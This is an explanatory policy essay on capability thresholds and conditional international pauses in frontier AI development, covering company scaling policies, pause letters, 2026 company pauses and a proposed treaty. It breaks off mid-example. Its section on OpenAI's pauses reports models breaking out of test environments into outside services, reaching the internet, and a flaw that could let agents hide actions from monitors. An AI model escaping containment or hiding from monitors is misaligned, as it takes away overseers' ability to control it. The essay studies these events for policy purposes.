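# Capability Thresholds as Triggers for an International Pause in AI Development

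## Scaling policies, pause demands and the idea of a shared trigger

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Since 2023 several of them have published rules on what they will do once a model can cause grave harm, for instance by coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. In the same period, scientists and campaign groups have asked these companies, or governments if the companies refuse, to stop training stronger models. The idea of an international pause with an agreed trigger draws on both the company rules and the calls to stop. States would agree in advance on a warning sign and promise to halt development if it appeared. No states have signed such an agreement yet.

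A conditional pause is a halt in AI development that begins only when an agreed warning sign, the trigger, occurs. The obvious candidate for the trigger is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a rule takes effect. The idea of a conditional pause is a response to fears that people will use AI to do great damage and that they will no longer be able to correct or stop an AI system, which researchers call loss of control.

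### What a scaling policy contains

A scaling policy is a company's published set of rules linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic issued the first version of its policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework.

The first threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, covers AI systems with "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. The threshold describes a real-world effect, such as a student getting materially closer to a weapon. A test score is not the same thing as that effect,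 so Anthropic's staff have to infer from evaluations whether a model has reached the threshold.

For a model that has reached this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. ASL stands for AI safety level, a numbering loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The safeguards include filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security controls. Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the filters.

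A list of safeguards can stop development only if the company also promises not to continue without them. OpenAI makes this promise most plainly, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires adequate safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. If OpenAI reached Critical without them, it would have to stop work on the model, which would be a pause by one company. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

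Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Under the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy or even store a model past the threshold only with the required safeguards in place. It dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, while noting that it remains free to pause. The current policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the second group. Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others kept training, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On that argument, a threshold that binds a single company burdens it heavily and may protect nobody. This is the main case, from the companies' side, for a threshold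 that binds them all.

### Demands for a pause

The best-known demand for a pause is older than any of these policies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

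They argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control, and that nobody was planning for the consequences with the care they warranted. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate would continue.

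One passage of the letter anticipates the later debate. The signatories quote OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to train them. They reply that this point has come. OpenAI and the signatories agreed, at least on paper, that some condition would justify restraint, but disagreed about whether it had been met.

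The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, but no laboratory paused. On 29 March, the day The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on the letter, the British government released a paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation".

Later demands dropped the end date. *Taking control*, a policy paper from October 2023, argues that scaling, the training of ever larger models, creates a risk of human extinction that could arrive very soon. It also describes a brief opportunity, because frontier systems were by then powerful enough to alarm governments but not yet to cause extinction. It proposes moving frontier work into one secure international facility to keep the risk below an acceptable level. This is stricter than a six-month pause, though some frontier research would continue.

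The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes further. Its signatories, more than 134,000 by the institute's count, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

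A ban of this kind is an unconditional halt, a stop that begins at once, or at a limit already reached, and lasts until safety is shown. The name can mislead, because the Statement has conditions too. They govern how the halt ends. In a conditional pause there is a condition on how it begins, and until that condition holds developers may carry on. The practical difference is in who has to prove something today. Under an unconditional halt the developer must show that continuing is safe. Under a conditional pause somebody must first show that a model has become dangerous. (The Statement is also loose about its object. The call contains no measure of capability or computing power, so a company could endorse it and keep training, on the view that its next model falls well short of superintelligence.)

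### The if-then commitment

The if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or risk appears, connects the company rules to the pause demands. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made early and prominent use of it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which circulated as a preprint before *Science* published it on 20 May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the founders of modern machine learning, and four of their 23 co-authors worked at Chinese universities. The paper calls on the major AI companies to set out promptly, in enough detail for independent scrutiny, the specific safety measures they will take if they find specific "red-line capabilities" in their systems.

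In the paper, Bengio and colleagues treat these company promises as a stopgap until regulation is complete. Their larger proposal is for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", so that strict requirements take effect if progress is fast and relax if it slows. For exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could get round human control, they want governments to be ready to license development, and to "halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections exist. The paper thus proposes both if-then policies and a government power to stop work within a few paragraphs. It does not explain how several governments would agree on the milestones, or what would happen if one halted and another did not.

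Four months later, Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave the idea its fullest early treatment. It uses the formula "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and adds that developers will delay deployment or development if they need to. In Karnofsky's worked example, a model crosses what he calls a tripwire if its advice could give a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions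 should neither deploy nor keep the model. Because it would be late to start building defences once a model had crossed the tripwire, Karnofsky expects the rule to mean pausing development at the first warning signs that the tripwire is near.

A pause under an if-then commitment therefore lasts exactly as long as the safeguards lag behind the capability. If the safeguards are ready in time, there is no pause. People who expect dangerous capabilities within a year or two and people who expect them in decades or never can accept the same text, because the first group thinks it will soon restrict development and the second thinks it will require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky considers this a chief advantage, and Bengio and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for much the same reason.

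Both papers acknowledge that the weak point is knowing when the "if" condition has been met. Bengio and colleagues write that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a model that fails a test may pass after further training or in a slightly different setting. They conclude that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins. Karnofsky proposes that the rule take effect when tests suggest that a tripwire is close. He also concedes that the framework probably cannot be made conservative enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

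Karnofsky discloses that he has a stake in the subject. He is married to Anthropic's president, has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2023 worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define scaling policies and argue for them publicly. He nevertheless wants stronger enforcement than the companies were offering. Nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, he writes, so keeping risks low will also require regulation and probably international coordination. He thought practice might be mature enough for regulators to build on in about two years, around autumn 2026. In July 2026 Anthropic still introduced its policy as "our voluntary framework".

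### What companies and governments promised at Seoul

The closest that companies and governments have come to a joint text on thresholds is a set of voluntary commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's page of the same title (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

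Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to assess whether a model had breached them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The companies were to set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate, and to align them with relevant international agreements. A company would develop or deploy a model further only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds.

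That last promise is a written conditional pause, signed by most of the leading developers, and it covers development as well as release. But under the same text, each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the signatories say that their approaches "may evolve". A threshold may also be based on estimated risk or on the safeguards in place, so two companies could keep the promise while measuring quite different things.

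A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It names two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningful help to non-state groups in getting chemical or biological weapons, and the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by self-replication without permission. The signatories "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia "to identify thresholds" at which risks would be severe without mitigation, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The statement does not use the word "halt" or promise any action when a model crosses a threshold. The UK government's press notice, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that countries had agreed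 for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds", which is firmer than what the ministers signed. China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The companies promised to stop at thresholds they set themselves, while the governments promised to look for common thresholds but not to stop at them. A shared trigger would need both common thresholds and a duty to stop. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) describes a treaty with both. States would halt AI development when their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, decided that AI had come too close to loss of control.

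By late 2026 AI companies had taken up part of the idea. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company is "pacing" its work and sometimes pauses internal training to do so. AI companies now use "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. On 30 November OpenAI asked other developers to agree on common thresholds and to show sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

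One reading of this history is that people who trust scaling policies and people who want a halt already agree that some capabilities should stop development, and still have to settle which ones, who measures them and how to bind every developer at once. Another is that a conditional pause will inherently come too late, because it lets development continue until someone can prove danger. The warning time, the interval between the trigger and a dangerous level of capability, may then be too short to use. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the second reading. It suggests that a trigger written in 2020 might have been AI that appears deceptive or misaligned, and argues that models have since met or nearly met that description while development has continued.

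## What companies did when models reached their own thresholds

An if-then commitment requires no pause when the safeguards are ready, so a model can cross a threshold without one. When that happens, the company may have prepared in time, or it may have been easily satisfied with its own preparations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models at or near one of their thresholds, and both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly for other reasons. An international trigger would use many of the same mechanisms, so it matters how well they have worked.

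### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of AI safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reproduces the passage. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this promise covered deployment as well as development. It applied regardless of what other companies did.

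Anthropic loosened some of the rules around the promise well before it changed the promise itself. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but no longer requires the stricter safeguards by itself, because the company had concluded that models at this level did not need them. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, and lengthened one of the intervals that prompt a full assessment from three months to six. It still described its policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

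The first real use of the system came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the relevant models. It did not halt development. By then it had built the required filters, called classifiers, and found it could run them at reasonable cost. Anthropic credits the policy with this because staff had to treat the safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Nobody can check what the company would have built without the policy, but if-then commitments are meant to produce this kind of result.

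Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise, partly because of the collective action problem. Anthropic also found thresholds hard to use in practice. It had hoped that when a model reached one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold or only come close, a condition it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

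Governments had also moved slowly, American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company to put in place. These political and engineering problems played a part too. Anthropic cites the think tank RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation were to blame.

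Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. That is a fair point in its favour, but the company still removed its commitment to pause before it reached the levels where it expected to need it.

Two narrower promises remain, in an appendix about competitors. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every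 competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety matches theirs.

Neither promise binds Anthropic if even one careless rival is close behind, the situation in which people most fear a race. Anthropic would then weigh risk against benefit in a published risk report, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would decide whether to continue. If the argument for continuing relies heavily on the risk that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, must also approve. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It has revised the policy four more times, and the latest version, from July 2026, still contains the appendix.

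### GPT-6 Astra crosses OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has declared a model to be over the highest threshold in its policy. It designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards at this level even during development, so the designation should change what happens inside the company before any release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, oversees the policy and recommends which safeguards to require.

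OpenAI gave its first warning on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessment, the company had concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It had released the first model it treated as High, the level below, only in February.

OpenAI acted on the doubt about Astra without waiting for proof. It paused only the internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions on its own), including in training and testing.

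Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff were moving safety and alignment research into the new environments first. OpenAI estimated that monitoring inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference itself. After the most serious kind of alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

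In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model scored perfectly on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

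In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, considering both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks provide further protection when the model doesn't refuse, so the remaining 8.5 percent is not the share of attacks that would succeed. OpenAI also built tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding system instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

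OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

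OpenAI began the release 27 days after it first said that Astra might be Critical, and two days after it said that Astra was. The company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the meantime, but it does not say how long it delayed the release. Outsiders learned at the same time that OpenAI considered the model dangerous and that it considered the model safe enough, so there was no period in which anyone could dispute the second judgment.

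### OpenAI's pauses after incidents

The larger interruptions at OpenAI came after models had misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, models in a test broke out of their controlled environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped using its frontier models in research computing clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code and then decided on the remaining workloads one by one.

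For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued. It restarted the large run once it had put its own new safety and security requirements in place, and on 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

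It is not entirely clear whether the Hugging Face breach alone caused OpenAI's August pause. On 18 August OpenAI attributed its decision to slow down to both the breach and evidence that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later it described the training pause as following the breach and said the purpose was to harden the training infrastructure. The threshold probably contributed, but the breach came first and most of the new controls respond directly to it.

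Astra was not involved in the breach, and OpenAI had not designated any other model as Critical. The models that did the damage were therefore below the threshold that would have required the strictest safeguards during development. They escaped because of what they tried to do and because the barriers around them were weak, and measuring ability alone would not have revealed either factor.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

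Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

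The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, from a statement covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had published findings from a pilot review done earlier in the year. The review found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

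Between the two events, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The reason again concerned how the model tends to behave. KTVU gives no release date.

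### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for the next generation than it had at the time, and wanted the weeks to reach it. No threshold had triggered the delay, and Amodei wrote that it was not a response to an incident or to a credible concern about one.

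Anthropic is continuing smaller internal research during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company is moving well over 100 people from capabilities work to security, alignment and monitoring, and setting up restricted computing environments to protect model weights from theft. Separately, it has postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing that these postponements have been costly.

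Anthropic has also introduced a waiting period, which it calls experimental. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research may begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable ones. Amodei wants legislation to impose a much longer wait on the whole industry.

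Fourteen days is short, but the rule covers AI-assisted research, which the training delay does not restrict. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought that much of the gain came from AI assistance, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Postponing one large training run by six weeks therefore slows a company by less than six weeks if its existing models keep speeding up its research.

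Amodei said he could extend Anthropic's six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has given outsiders no criteria for judging whether that progress is enough. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would be tempted to expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Both arguments are reasonable, and outsiders cannot determine whether the pause is real.

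Amodei justified the delay by a new internal standard, without relying on a lead or on rivals' good conduct. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the clear lead required for the first of the two promises in the policy Anthropic rewrote in February will seldom exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but added, without specifying a threshold, that "we would stop" if the company came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

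Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded since 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the rise does not fit well with the idea that markets punish any company that slows down alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community at the time.

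### Whether the thresholds worked

The stops of 2026 differ in what set them off and in how much they stopped.

| Stop | Cause | Scope | Length | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra work, from 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Astra activities short of the new security controls | Different for each workload | When each workload met the controls |
| OpenAI, training pause disclosed 18 August | Hugging Face breach, with the Astra finding in the background | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | 28 August for the largest run, under OpenAI's own new requirements |
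| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 1 October, after OpenAI's own tests and repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release of one model | No end date given | No date given |
| Anthropic, from November | Higher internal standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | January 2027, if Anthropic is satisfied |

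Defenders of scaling policies can point to the first row. OpenAI acted 25 days before it was sure that Astra was Critical. It stopped the work that lacked protection, let the rest continue and then restricted the most dangerous functions. This is close to Karnofsky's formula, in which a delay lasts until safeguards catch up. Anthropic also introduced its ASL-3 protections while still unsure whether it had to. Both companies acted despite their uncertainty, whereas sceptics of vague thresholds might have expected them to use it as an excuse to do nothing.

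The evidence on the other side concerns the quality of the safeguards, which the companies judged for themselves. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August because its new requirements were in place. About three weeks later, a research model got onto the internet. OpenAI contained it, and stopping a model quickly is part of what the controls are for, but the agents OpenAI then used to test its defences found several more ways out. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, yet before the end of September it was holding back Astra's successor over unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI appears to have set the standard for going ahead too low in August, and no outside body could have set it higher.

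OpenAI came to think that its thresholds were not enough. On 18 August, less than two weeks after the Astra warning, it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This can be read as learning from experience, but OpenAI was also rewriting its rules just as they began to constrain it, as Anthropic did in February.

Companies built safeguards in response to the thresholds and accepted the burden of doing so. There is much less evidence that a threshold can stop development. In the Astra case, engineers could supply most of the missing protections within weeks, so the commitment never had to hold for long. It would have to hold much longer if a capability arrived a year before its safeguards. Anthropic has withdrawn its unconditional promise for that situation, and OpenAI's promise has not yet been tested by it.

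## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, clause by clause

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic judged for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough for them to continue. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give that judgment to public bodies and require governments to act on it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate, proposed the treaty. Its director, Otto Barten, described the idea in TIME on 15 November 2024. In March 2025 he and two co-authors published a paper with detailed provisions, and its version of the treaty differs from the article's more than readers might expect from the shared name.

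### The article: one distant trigger

The article's single central promise is that signatory countries, including at least the United States and China, would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came "too close to loss of control". Barten expected the most powerful countries, once they had signed, to check on each other and prevent uncontrollable AI elsewhere, because both would be in their own interest.

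Barten had earlier asked for a stricter limit. In July 2023 he and Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The United States and Britain, home to the leading laboratories, would go first and a treaty would follow. In May 2024 Barten's *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late* set a later trigger, under which governments would have to make laboratories pause when AI reached "near-takeover levels". The November article proposed a treaty based on that condition.

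His reasons for waiting were partly political. Many people find an immediate global pause hard to accept, he wrote, because the missing pieces of human-level AI may take a long time to arrive. He also asked whether a pause was necessary yet, given how much good the technology can do, and cited the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, that such fears resemble "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". He still wanted the treaty signed early. Another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind today's language models, might put human-level AI within a few months' training. (The same leap could also carry developers past the trigger before anyone noticed, which is the heart of the timing objection.)

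In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), a May episode of the London Futurists podcast, Barten called PauseAI's stricter position intellectually defensible. He described his own proposal as a combination of two ideas he found promising, an international safety treaty and the companies' scaling policies, but added that it was a little unclear what the companies had committed to.

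The article leaves it to the AI safety institutes to decide how close is too close. Barten argues that they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, do not depend on the mostly private laboratories. On the podcast he said he would not leave the decision to developers because they focus almost entirely on making models more capable and own shares. He considered academics only somewhat better, since they want to publish before their rivals do. He thought developers would probably stop by themselves if the danger were completely obvious, so the institutes matter most in disputed cases. His argument addresses commercial interests but not the possibility that a government, which pays the institute's staff, wants its own country's companies to win.

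The treaty would leave most AI unaffected. Barten judged all AI that existed in November 2024 to be far below the level of loss of control, and he exempted future narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or finding medicines. Developers could build more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was less than, "say, 0.002% per year".

That last allowance puts the burden of proof on developers, as people who want an unconditional halt would do today. Under the treaty, the burden applies only after the trigger, when a developer must prove safety to a numerical standard or stop. The treaty is therefore permissive at first and then very strict, and its effect depends on when the institutes decide to switch regimes.

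### The paper: permanent oversight

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews others' proposals since 2023 and recommends a treaty of its own. This treaty would apply much earlier than the one in the article. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would come under supervision, whether or not anyone suspected it of being dangerous.

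Scholefield and colleagues regard training compute as an "initial filter", because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models and regulators can detect and count the chips. They review proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP but do not choose a figure. The institutes would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, revise it and add other measures if they wished. Like the article, the treaty names who will set the limit but leaves the limit undefined. Setting a compute figure is far easier than defining "too close", however, and the European Union and the Biden administration had both set one by then.

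Above the threshold, developers face audits of their models, security and management. For the model audits, an institute or another public body runs evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They do this during development, at intervals the institutes approve, with grey-box or white-box access. An auditor with black-box access can only type questions and read the answers. Full white-box access lets the auditor study the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model to see what it does when it no longer refuses requests.

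This kind of access is both valuable and awkward because the auditor sees what a spy would most like to steal. Scholefield and colleagues point out that institutes may be able to run such tests only on models built in their own country, and would then have to recognise each other's results. In practice, China would have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. The paper corrects the article, which had listed China among the countries with an institute. China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

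Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. Security auditors would check how well the developer protects its code and weights, which matters for a pause because a government cannot pause a stolen copy. Governance auditors would examine how the developer assesses risks and prepares for emergencies. They would also examine its safety culture, a nuclear industry term for whether staff really give safety priority. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency judge safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees.

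Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one uses, as far as they can. Governments would also track chip sales, search for data centres remotely and allow inspections, possibly by an international body to reduce suspicion between states. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states "should ensure its development is paused".

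Scholefield and colleagues reject one feature of several other proposals, an international laboratory that may keep working above the limit when everyone else has to stop. The 2023 policy paper *Taking control* proposed such a facility. Refusing the exemption prevents the race from continuing inside a joint project. But one of the proposed laboratories was meant to study how to make advanced AI safe, and without it researchers would have to find the evidence for ending a pause in weaker models or in the paused model itself.

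| | Article, November 2024 | Paper, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules begin | When AI is "too close to loss of control" | When a model exceeds a compute threshold |
| Risks | Loss of control | Loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use |
| Before any pause | No listed duties for developers | Audits of models, security and governance; reports from cloud providers |
| Who judges | AI safety institutes | AI safety institutes, with private auditors for some tasks |
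| What stops | Potentially unsafe training in every signatory country | Development of the model with unacceptable risk |
| Numerical limit | 0.002 percent a year, as an example | None; institutes may ask for proof against "quantified levels" |

The paper's version fits the events of 2026 better. OpenAI's agents caused damage when the company had placed none of them at its highest threshold. An institute waiting only for AI to come close to loss of control might have had no reason to be inside the company. Under the paper's treaty, the institute's staff would already have been testing the models if they exceeded the compute threshold, and auditors would have examined the barriers around them. Several weaknesses came to light only after the breach, and an audit might have found some of them sooner.

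The paper asks more of states from the first day than the article, whose appeal was that a government could sign and notice almost no change until danger was near. The paper's treaty would "ideally" cover military as well as civilian models, so signatories would immediately be accepting foreign scrutiny of their most sensitive computing projects. Scholefield and colleagues concede that an agreement may require politicians and the public to see the risk differently. They think people may react only to concrete harm, so they want countries to set up incident reporting, security audits and reporting by cloud providers beforehand, none of which has to wait for a treaty.

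### One imagined model

Suppose an American company wants to train a new model on rented chips. The cloud provider checks the company's identity and reports its computing use to an authority in Washington. The training run exceeds the compute threshold, so the treaty applies before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

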